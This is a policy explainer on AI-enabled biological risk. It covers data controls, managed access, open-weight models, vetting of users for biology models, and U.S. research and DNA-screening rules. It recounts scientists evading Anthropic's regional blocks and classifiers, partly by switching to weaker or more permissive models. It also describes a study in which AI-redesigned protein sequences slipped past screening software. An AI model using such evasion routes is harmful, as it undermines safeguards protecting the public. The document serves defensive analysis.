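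Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to work with patient records. But those systems have not had to support large AI training runs, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may need special computing clusters. A small university group might find the controlled data much harder to use, even with permission.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict the large collections of viral sequences already online. It also assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn about that trait. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread. If that approach works well enough, strict controls at the upper levels would achieve less than their designers hope. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about any virus that was causing a serious outbreak, because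 rapid sharing can save lives. That exception is sensible, but it would release the data when nobody could be sure how attackers might use them.

Support for the general idea is fairly broad. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the proposal in *Science*. In August 2026, RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). In a memo, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) calls for broad access to federal biological data, with proportionate controls on the sensitive part.

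### Managed access and testing before release

Under managed access, a developer keeps control of a model and decides who may use it and for what. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed a version for NTI in January 2026 that bases access on the tool's risk (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* lists the framework's three elements as risk levels, tiered access and ways to verify that users are legitimate.

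*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have launched products for the life sciences, and that advanced capabilities are increasingly available only through managed programs for businesses. Of the models Epoch AI surveyed, just 3.8% were available only through a programming interface, the usual way to let people query a model without giving them a copy.

A large company can afford to run servers and review applications for access, but a professor with a two-year grant may not. Posting the model online costs almost nothing and brings more users and citations. A rule that required managed access without funding it would therefore put academic developers at a disadvantage. Managed access may also become less protective over time because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, general-purpose AI systems may become able to reproduce some functions of restricted tools.

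Developers could test a model before release to find out whether it needs such restrictions. But experts have not agreed on which capabilities matter or how to measure them, as Pannu told Congress. The most direct test would be to build what the model designs, but that would be reckless if the design might be dangerous. Testers therefore have to rely on computer predictions or harmless substitutes, and neither is conclusive.

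### What Pannu asked Congress to do

Pannu made five recommendations in her December 2025 testimony, two of which deal directly with this gap. She asked Congress to authorise CAISI to define the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose risks to society. She also asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up a framework for controls on biological data. The other three recommendations were to track the capabilities of AI systems and laboratory robots, update laboratory biosafety rules to cover AI-designed agents, and pass a law on gene synthesis.

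CAISI would draw up a list of "capabilities of concern" and revise it at least every six months. Pre-release test results would determine which safeguards a developer should apply. For example, the developer of a future model that could design many kinds of working viruses might have to keep the model's code and weights private.

This approach fits biology much better than a threshold based on computation or revenue, because it would cover a small academic model that could do something dangerous and exempt a huge but harmless one. But developers can know before training whether a computation threshold will apply to them, while a capability may become apparent only after training. CAISI would have to write definitions that a small laboratory could apply by itself. It would also need legal powers over thousands of researchers, whereas it currently works through voluntary agreements with a handful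 of companies.

Pannu noted that some developers had voluntarily removed data on viruses and toxins, but no government-backed panel had advised them on what to remove. She wanted the science office to base its framework on something like the five levels, which she helped to design, and the federal government to support trusted research environments. She argued that limits on a narrow set of pathogen data would be nothing new in principle, because scientists already accept restrictions on medical and financial records to protect privacy. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not enacted either recommendation.

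### Two Senate bills on biological data

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (S. 4069) in March 2026. The bill would give NIST two years to set standards that make biological data from certain federally funded research suitable for training AI models. NIST would also provide cybersecurity frameworks for the agencies and researchers who handle the data and create a public database where agencies could publish it.

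The bill would not regulate AI models, privately funded data or the people who download datasets. It does not mention weapons, set sensitivity levels or create penalties. One clause lets NIST's director decide that a dataset is not "artificial intelligence-ready" even if it meets the definition. A director might use this clause to hold back a dangerous dataset, but the clause does not state that purpose.

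S. 4069 is mainly a competitiveness bill, as its sponsors say in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American Leadership in AI and Biotech* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). It might slightly increase the risk. If good data are what biological models lack most, a law that produces more of them will improve dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, unless another rule protects the sensitive data.

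A second bill, S. 4770, comes closer to what Pannu wanted. The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) would pay a national laboratory to build a single point of access to biological data, with security tiers based on how sensitive the data are. It would authorise up to $500 million over five years and limit access for adversarial countries and countries that do not share their own data. Young introduced it in June with three other senators from both parties.

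Even this bill would protect only data held in the new system or connected to it. It would not stop a laboratory from posting the same data elsewhere, and it would leave officials to decide which data are sensitive. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing them.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When a company finds a flaw in a model on its own servers, it can add a classifier, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people hold, and it may never learn how they use them. Epoch AI cautions that there may be technical limits to how far anyone can secure an open-weight model.

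Many of the legal duties described so far therefore have much less effect on open-weight models, even chatbots large enough to be covered. State laws require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but do not stop them from giving the weights away. Developers also cannot report misuse they never hear about. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, issued a week after the weights went online, would not remove them from anyone's computer. Any rule meant to control an open-weight model has to take effect before release.

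Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. A closed chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request protects the public only until an open-weight chatbot can answer it equally well. With biological models there may be no such delay, because developers often release some of the most capable ones openly from the start.

Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of the biology models on its list, far below the share of open-source tools in RAND Europe's Red group. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one covers a broad list and the other covers 13 selected tools, and open-source software does not always include trained weights. A capable team could probably rebuild some of the models whose weights are private, since 58% of the models in Epoch AI's survey came with public code for running them and 46% with public training data.

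### The case for openness

Much ordinary research relies on open models. About one in five of the models Epoch AI surveyed are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Adapting a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, so a laboratory with little money can work on diseases that companies neglect as unprofitable.

Openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims. Having the weights let researchers discover that Evo 2's filter was reversible. If the model had been available only on its developers' servers, the public might still believe that the filter worked. Teran worries about the opposite trend, in which companies build their most powerful models on private data and outsiders no longer know what those models can do.

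Open models may also help with defence. Pannu expects AI to improve the early detection of outbreaks and the development of treatments, but warns that companies may not invest enough in this work. Public laboratories and universities, which benefit most from free models, would then have to do more of it.

These are strong arguments against restricting most biological models, and none of the proposals described here would restrict more than a small minority of models or datasets. They are weaker arguments for publishing the weights of a model that can design a dangerous virus, because approved scientists could use it on a secure system and independent testers could examine it there. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that data controls could make it safer to release models openly. If the data needed to give a model dangerous abilities were hard to get, developers would have less reason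 to keep its weights private. That would work only for abilities that a model cannot learn from data already online, and researchers do not yet know which abilities those are.

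## Rules for users and researchers

Keeping a capable biology model on secure servers helps only if somebody decides who may use it. So far AI companies have decided this themselves, mostly without any law requiring them to vet users. The federal government has concentrated on researchers, by attaching conditions to the money it gives their laboratories.

### What companies can do and what the law requires

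A company can verify who its customers are, give vetted biologists capabilities that it withholds from everyone else, monitor how people use its model, suspend users who break its rules, and report suspicious conduct to the authorities. It checks identities and vets people before giving them access, relying mainly on documents and affiliations. It can monitor their use afterwards only if it can see the conversations.

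No federal law appears to require AI companies in general to take any of these steps against weapons risk. The Congressional Research Service describes the industry's biosecurity measures as standards and self-governance. General laws still apply. Sanctions law, for example, bars American companies from serving certain foreign people and governments, whatever they want the product for. But banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and chatbot companies have no equivalent duty. Representative Greg Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that the country is counting on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

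The state laws on frontier developers regulate user checks only indirectly. If a large developer promises in its safety framework to vet biologists, that promise becomes enforceable, but the developer can leave it out. The laws mostly do not require developers to report misuse that has not yet hurt anyone.

### How a laboratory gets access to GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research, including genome analysis, experiment planning and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). During the earlier trial period, OpenAI's *Request access* form listed "beneficial use" among the principles for choosing applicants, meaning that the organisation had to be doing legitimate scientific research.

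OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current procedure, which is open to organisations that have a business contract with OpenAI. A member authorised to represent the organisation signs in, completes its verification, and describes the research and the intended use. OpenAI reviews the application and decides how much access the organisation qualifies for. A verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms and prices and authorise activation. Finally, the organisation switches the model on for approved individuals only.

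A laboratory at an American university can apply through a separate academic plan if the university has no enterprise contract. The lead scientist or a designated lab lead submits the application. A university email address is not enough, because each approval covers only one laboratory.

OpenAI grants two levels of access. The "Discovery" tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The "Research" tier is for frontier biological work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for a limited set of organisations. Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring, and their organisation needs a further review to move to the Research tier. Organisations in either tier may not share their access with outsiders or build a public product on it.

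Biologists who want to use OpenAI's ordinary models for legitimate work can apply to another program. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The form also covers the customer's precautions, including a channel for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The customer must notify OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, but the terms do not require it to warn the government.

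These checks should keep out an anonymous novice, but a qualified scientist who lies about the purpose of the work could still pass. OpenAI must rely on the laboratory to notice such a person, which is presumably why it asks about insider controls.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so most biologists must use its Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists vetted life scientists among that model's users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company worked with the federal government to develop its biology access program. That partnership does not require other developers to create one.

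### The scientists who got round Anthropic's limits

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. All of the scientists had bypassed controls that block users from regions where the company does not offer its service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes them as "working scientists" and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It omits their names, institutions and countries, partly because the company was uncertain of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

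The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military research institute to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to other, more permissive models.

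In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used some of its weakest ones. The company thinks Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the work. But weakening a virus by removing a gene requires knowing what the gene does, and someone could use the same knowledge to preserve or strengthen the virus.

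The last two cases involved redesigning toxins, largely for use as medicines. The classifiers mostly did not intervene. Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

A classifier cannot reliably distinguish legitimate research from a weapons project, because both can involve the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. Researchers can also be sincerely mistaken about the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet biological weapons program believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

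Anthropic therefore also considered who the scientists worked for and what they concealed. Both are useful clues but can have innocent explanations. Military institutes also do defensive medical research, and a scientist in a blocked region has to hide their location to use Claude. In the last two cases, Anthropic says it banned the users for breaking its regional rules. The company could establish the users' locations much more easily than their intentions.

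A user's affiliation can be a misleading sign of risk. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that excluded everyone at such institutions would mostly exclude people doing harmless work, while a dangerous person at a respected university could still get access.

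Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs such a program, and outsiders cannot check the anonymous cases. The argument is still fairly convincing, because a company that cannot judge a request by its wording needs to know something about the person who sent it. None of this shows that the scientists in these cases were making weapons, though the CBS News headline *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* may leave that impression.

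### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people, because so few users want to make a weapon. An example with invented figures shows how large the effect is.

Suppose an AI service has a million users, one of whom is malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. The detector will almost certainly catch the malicious user, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent users, so anyone it flags has only about a 0.1% chance of being malicious.

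Catching every malicious user would hardly change this, because the thousand innocent people would still be flagged. The company would have to lower the false alarm rate or screen a group with a higher share of malicious users. If one user in 10,000 were malicious, the same detector would produce about ten false alarms for each true one.

A second, fully independent check with the same accuracy would also help, clearing all but about one of the thousand innocent people in the original example. But real checks are rarely independent. A vaccine researcher who studies a dangerous virus might fail both checks for the same reason.

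The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If it passes the question to a less capable model, the scientist loses some time or gets a worse answer. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that Anthropic updated its classifiers in August 2026 and cut these redirections for biology questions by roughly 85%, which suggests many of the earlier ones were avoidable. Suspending an account can halt a project, and reporting a scientist to the police could end a career.

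A law that made companies report every automated flag would therefore be a bad idea, since investigators would receive the names of a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. A more sensible law would require a report only after a person had reviewed the case and found clear evidence, such as a stated wish to hurt people. This would mostly catch amateurs because, as Anthropic notes, sophisticated actors hide their intentions. It would still be useful if AI helps novices most, but experts disagree about whether it does.

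### The federal policy on high-risk research

Executive Order 14292, of May 2025, directed the government to stop funding the most dangerous biological research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, sets detailed rules for carrying out that order. They bind scientists who receive or apply for federal life sciences money, institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. They also cover companies that take such money for their research.

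An institution that takes federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research, including projects paid for by others. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any privately funded project that falls within the policy's definitions of dangerous or potentially dangerous work. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, though a refusal could count against them if they later apply for funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that private research had long been mostly outside federal biosafety policy, apart from the Select Agent Program. According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping dangerous research everywhere in the country would take new legislation.

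The policy's main ban is on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The ban applies if a project could seriously harm society and is intended to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, and for research in other foreign countries by institutions or individuals of concern.

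Research that could have one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding after a review. The scientist and a committee at the institution first assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent the project from becoming dangerous. An independent federal body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, to confirm that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. If any federally funded project later appears to meet that definition, the scientist must stop the work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

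A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of all declarations that a project poses no such risk. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns of possible liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain federal money by making false statements. For a university that depends on federal grants, a five-year exclusion could be far more serious than the $1 million fines in the state AI laws.

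The policy covers computer-designed work when a proposal includes plans to make the result. Suppose a university team uses a biological AI model to design variants of a virus. The policy does not prohibit building the model or designing the variants. But if the team seeks federal money to make a variant that could spread more easily, it must go through the same checks as for a variant found any other way. The exemption for computational work does not apply if the project involves a country, institution or person of concern.

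The policy's definitions largely explain this exemption. Dangerous gain-of-function research is research "with a biological agent", which means a microbe, infectious material, a component of either, or a toxin. A sequence in a computer file cannot infect anyone or escape from a laboratory. A ban on computational design could also obstruct much work on drugs and vaccines.

But the exemption does not fit well with the policy's own definition of serious harm to society, which can include an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself. A published design for a dangerous virus would be an example. A federally funded team could produce that design, and a laboratory without federal money could then try to make the virus without the policy's review, though the laws on weapons and select agents would still apply. For now, the White House science office will convene a group of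 agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the administration chose this kind of oversight over a ban on funding biological research that uses AI.

The new definition suits AI-designed organisms better than the earlier policies did, because those relied mainly on lists of known agents. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the provision for case-by-case review because no list could cover everything research might produce. But scientists can no longer look up whether their work is covered. They have to judge whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and experts may disagree. Even some scientists who support tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government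 will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Much will depend on the guidance that agencies write. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, keeps projects already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days to publish their guidance, which puts the deadline at 17 November 2026.

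### Privacy, free speech and small laboratories

A company that monitors its model's users may have to read their unpublished research. Anthropic's investigators saw grant applications and progress reports, and the company says that researchers accidentally disclose secrets that are valuable for defence. A scientist at a drug company could reasonably object to having their research read, even if it was harmless.

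Some customers can avoid such scrutiny. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without the company retaining their data, and it plans to offer storage that the customer controls. But Anthropic argues that detecting misuse requires at least basic data retention. One compromise could require retention only for the advanced biological capabilities and limit who at the company could read the records. Most customers could then keep their privacy, and the biologists who gave it up would get access to those capabilities.

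The Constitution's limits on searches apply to the government, so a company can generally review its own service without a warrant. If a law required the company to search conversations for evidence of crime, a defendant could argue that the company was acting as the government's agent and was bound by the same limits.

The First Amendment likewise restricts only the government, so a private company can decline to answer a question about virology. A law that made people identify themselves before asking one would be harder to defend, because American courts have long protected anonymous speech and the right to receive information. Such a law would probably be easier to defend if it covered only a few dangerous capabilities rather than biology in general. The July policy mostly avoids this dispute by setting conditions on funding. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of papers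 on potentially dangerous research but does not require it.

The burden on small laboratories is a stronger objection to both the company programs and the federal policy. A large drug company already has lawyers, security staff and a reporting line for misconduct, while a five-person laboratory may have none of these. OpenAI's terms also make the customer cover certain third-party claims if someone breaks the rules while using its access. OpenAI's academic plan reduces the cost by providing free seats, but only to laboratories at American universities. Independent researchers are unlikely to qualify for programs that vet organisations.

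The July policy requires an institutional review committee of at least five people with relevant scientific expertise and no conflicts of interest. A small biotechnology company might not employ five such people. The policy is unclear about who needs a committee. One passage requires one only for institutions whose federally funded research could become dangerous, while another requires one for every institution that receives any federal life sciences money. The agencies could remove much of the burden by adopting the narrower reading in their guidance or by letting small institutions share a committee.

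## Screening synthetic DNA orders: the method and the federal purchasing rule

A scientist who gets past an AI company's checks by hiding a project's purpose may still need to buy DNA, as may a laboratory that avoids most of the July 2026 research policy because it takes no federal money. Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, and in 2024 the White House announced that recipients of federal life sciences money would have to buy from suppliers that screen. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening of 5 November 2026, also called NSTM-6, replaces that rule with a stricter one, under which NIST will test suppliers' screening instead of letting them vouch for it themselves.

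### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university biologist orders a gene 1,000 nucleotides long. She sends the supplier the sequence along with her name, institution and delivery address. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

A long harmless sequence can contain a short dangerous one, so the software checks the order in overlapping pieces called windows. The 2024 federal framework set the window at 200 nucleotides, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The biologist's gene contains 801 windows of that length, each starting one nucleotide after the previous one.

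If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. If something does, an employee has to work out whether the match matters, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. This review is the expensive part of screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said in 2019 that companies can automate most of the process, but anything close to a match takes up a highly paid employee's time. WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper* reports her concern that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Some companies were losing patience with screening.

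The supplier next checks the customer. A checklist from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security covers both the person and the institution. The biologist should have a real affiliation and a legitimate need for the DNA, and there should be no red flags about her. Her institution should legally exist and either work in the life sciences or have another relevant use for synthetic DNA. The supplier might confirm that the university employs her and ask how the gene fits into her research.

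The supplier can then fill, delay or reject the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes. A supplier that still has serious doubts should also tell the authorities. Refusal alone does little, because the customer can try other companies and may need only one careless supplier.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order and of its dealings with the customer. If another company later reports the same person, an order that had looked innocent may look suspicious, and investigators could use the record to find out what that person had already received.

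### Why very short orders escape screening

Any minimum length is a compromise, because a lower one catches smaller pieces of dangerous DNA but produces more false alarms.

DNA has four kinds of nucleotide, so there are 4ⁿ possible sequences of length n. For ten nucleotides, that is about a million. The genome of a typical bacterium has several million nucleotides, so almost any ten-nucleotide sequence is likely to appear in it by chance, and a match that short is useless to the supplier. For 50 nucleotides, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences, so two unrelated ones will practically never be identical. Screening software also accepts near matches, which makes coincidences more common, but a close match over 50 nucleotides still usually means that the two sequences have a common origin.

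The November 2026 policy applies to orders of 50 or more nucleotides. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, the unit from which cells build proteins, so a strand of 50 can specify at most 16 amino acids, a small fragment of most proteins. Laboratories also buy many shorter strands, often about 20 nucleotides long, for routine work such as PCR tests. Screening them all would be expensive and produce many meaningless matches.

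### Resemblance and function

Comparing an order with a database shows whether it resembles a known sequence, but a sequence's danger depends on what it does in a living thing. Resemblance is often a good guide to this, though relying on it can flag harmless sequences and miss dangerous ones.

A gene from a deadly bacterium may perform a routine function that every bacterium needs. Reviewing an order that matches such a gene takes time without making anyone safer. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that counted as sequences of concern but posed no known risk.

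Screening can also miss a dangerous sequence, which is more worrying. Two proteins can have quite different sequences and still do the same job. Evolution has produced many such pairs, and people can now design them with AI tools. Gammack, the DNA company executive, warns that conventional screening becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while preserving a dangerous function.

Screening for function would address both problems, but it requires knowing what each sequence does, and biologists often don't, especially for sequences that do not occur in nature. Software can predict function, but the prediction may be wrong, and testing a dangerous sequence in the laboratory is itself risky. For the foreseeable future, suppliers will probably have to combine database matches with predictions and human judgement.

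### The Microsoft study of redesigned proteins

Researchers led by Microsoft tested this weakness in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of known harmful proteins, aiming to change each protein's sequence while keeping the structure that lets it function. They then ran the matching DNA sequences through several of the suppliers' screening programs to see how many the programs would flag.

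The programs missed many of the redesigned versions, and some did much worse than others. The researchers told the software makers, who wrote fixes. The makers released them before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times. After the update, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions the researchers considered most likely to work.

The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a prediction. They also did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and many of the redesigned proteins probably would not function. The remaining 3% therefore does not measure the share of real weapons that would get through. It also comes from one set of design tools, and newer tools may produce sequences that are harder for the updated programs to recognise.

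The study is good evidence that resemblance alone was an inadequate test, and fairly encouraging evidence that software makers can respond quickly once they know about a problem. But these companies learned of this one because researchers happened to look for it. The Hindustan Times argues that somebody has to fund regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them. A supplier could truthfully say that it screened every order even if it had never updated the good software it bought in 2024.

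Some developers also hope to use AI for defence. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. That would be useful in a DNA-making machine that stays offline, but the company's claim can't replace an independent test.

### Voluntary guidance, 2010 and 2023

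Private groups wrote the first screening software, and the government followed. Epstein and colleagues say American practice resulted from a series of reactive steps by both.

The first federal guidance, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, took effect on 13 October 2010. It was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA.

Even then, the government and the industry disagreed about how to treat a match. The federal "Best Match" method flagged an order based on the single closest match in a database of known sequences, while members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had a person review all the matches. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains that the federal method examined sequences at higher resolution and gave suppliers a definite rule, but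 that relying on one match was limiting. The health department acknowledged the criticism but replied that it would be hard to write clear, consistent criteria for when a person should look further.

Anyone who writes a screening rule still has to weigh automated checks against expert judgement. A rule that a computer can apply is cheap to follow, and an inspector can check whether a supplier did so. An expert may catch more, but two experts may disagree, and a company that wants the sale has a reason to prefer the more lenient expert.

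The 2023 guidance went much further. HHS still recommended screening for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, but said screening should expand to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods allowed. HHS set no date for this expansion, which would shift screening from what a sequence resembles towards what it does.

The guidance also covered more people. Customers, suppliers and resellers should all verify whoever receives DNA containing a sequence of concern and keep records of each transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. Makers of benchtop synthesizers should check their customers and have the machines identify sequences of concern before making them. The guidance was voluntary, so a supplier that ignored it could undercut suppliers that followed it.

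### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The April 2024 framework used federal research money to get around this problem. It could not require every supplier to screen, so it required grant recipients to buy from suppliers that did. Gronvall had recommended this in 2019, arguing that it would let suppliers that screen compete on equal terms and give suppliers a business reason to screen.

Suppliers had to attest that they followed the framework. They could use commercial, open-source or in-house software, and were supposed to apply any existing NIST standards. Manufacturers of benchtop machines had to track legitimate use of their equipment, including when it changed hands, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024).

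At least one university went beyond the framework's requirements. From 26 April 2025, Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the purchasing rule to all the university's life sciences research, regardless of who funded it. A single rule is easier to run than one that requires staff to check which grant will pay for each DNA order.

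Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quotes the order as saying that the new version should encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the order called for enforcement mechanisms. These terms suggest that the administration wanted stronger proof that suppliers were complying and did not think the framework asked too much of them.

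The replacement was due in August 2025 and came 15 months late. In the meantime, it was hard to know which rules applied. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had "nixed" the framework, while ASPR wrote on its website only that agencies would revise or replace it.

Under the framework, suppliers were also to start looking on 13 October 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. The new policy arrived about three weeks after the date.

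### What the November 2026 policy requires

The policy applies to recipients of federal life sciences funding and to subrecipients, which get their share through another organisation, such as a university that passes on part of a grant. Both must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies called "Adherent Suppliers". The health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these companies, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance.

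To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records of screening and customer interactions for at least eight years. Suppliers, machine makers and resellers can meet these requirements individually or jointly, which should help small suppliers because a partner could do part of the work.

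NIST has the largest job. It will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test whether dangerous orders can get past screeners and suppliers. NTI counts this testing among the policy's main strengths because it replaces a patchwork of companies' own attestations. The testing also partly addresses the problem the Microsoft study exposed, provided NIST repeats it as design tools improve.

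The table compares the new policy with the framework it replaces.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | Attests that it follows the framework | Meets federal standards and appears on a public list |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice, using NIST standards where available | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Length screened | Every 200-nucleotide window, with a change due in October 2026 | Orders of 50 or more nucleotides |
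| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners and suppliers both report |
| Benchtop machines | Makers check buyers and track legitimate use | Machines refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. This will make it harder for a supplier to hide a suspicious order to protect a sale. The authorities may also notice when the same customer has raised concerns at several companies that don't know about each other's concerns.

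How many reports the FBI receives depends on what counts as a flagged order. If every automatic match counted, the FBI would be swamped with useless reports, because nearly all matches will involve legitimate scientists, as with the AI companies' detectors. If an order counted only after a person had reviewed the match, there would be far fewer reports, but the decision would again depend on somebody's judgement. NIST is supposed to standardise the procedures and timelines, and how it defines a flagged order may be one of its more important choices.

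**Benchtop machines.** The 2024 framework already covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers, but checking the buyer does not show what the machine will later be used to make. Under the new policy, the machine must not start a job until a verified screener has checked the sequence the scientist entered and authorised it.

Some laboratories keep their machines off the internet to protect secret designs. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that modern cryptography can allow secure, centralised screening even for machines that never connect to a network. It also recommends a security certification system for the machines. That seems wise, since an owner can have years to tamper with a machine in private.

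A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal funds, similar to the penalties under the July research policy. Because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

The policy also ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act. The act allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf and keep part of what they recover. A laboratory manager who knew that a university was falsely certifying its DNA purchases could therefore have a financial reason to report it. An honest mistake would probably not create liability, but reckless disregard of the truth can.

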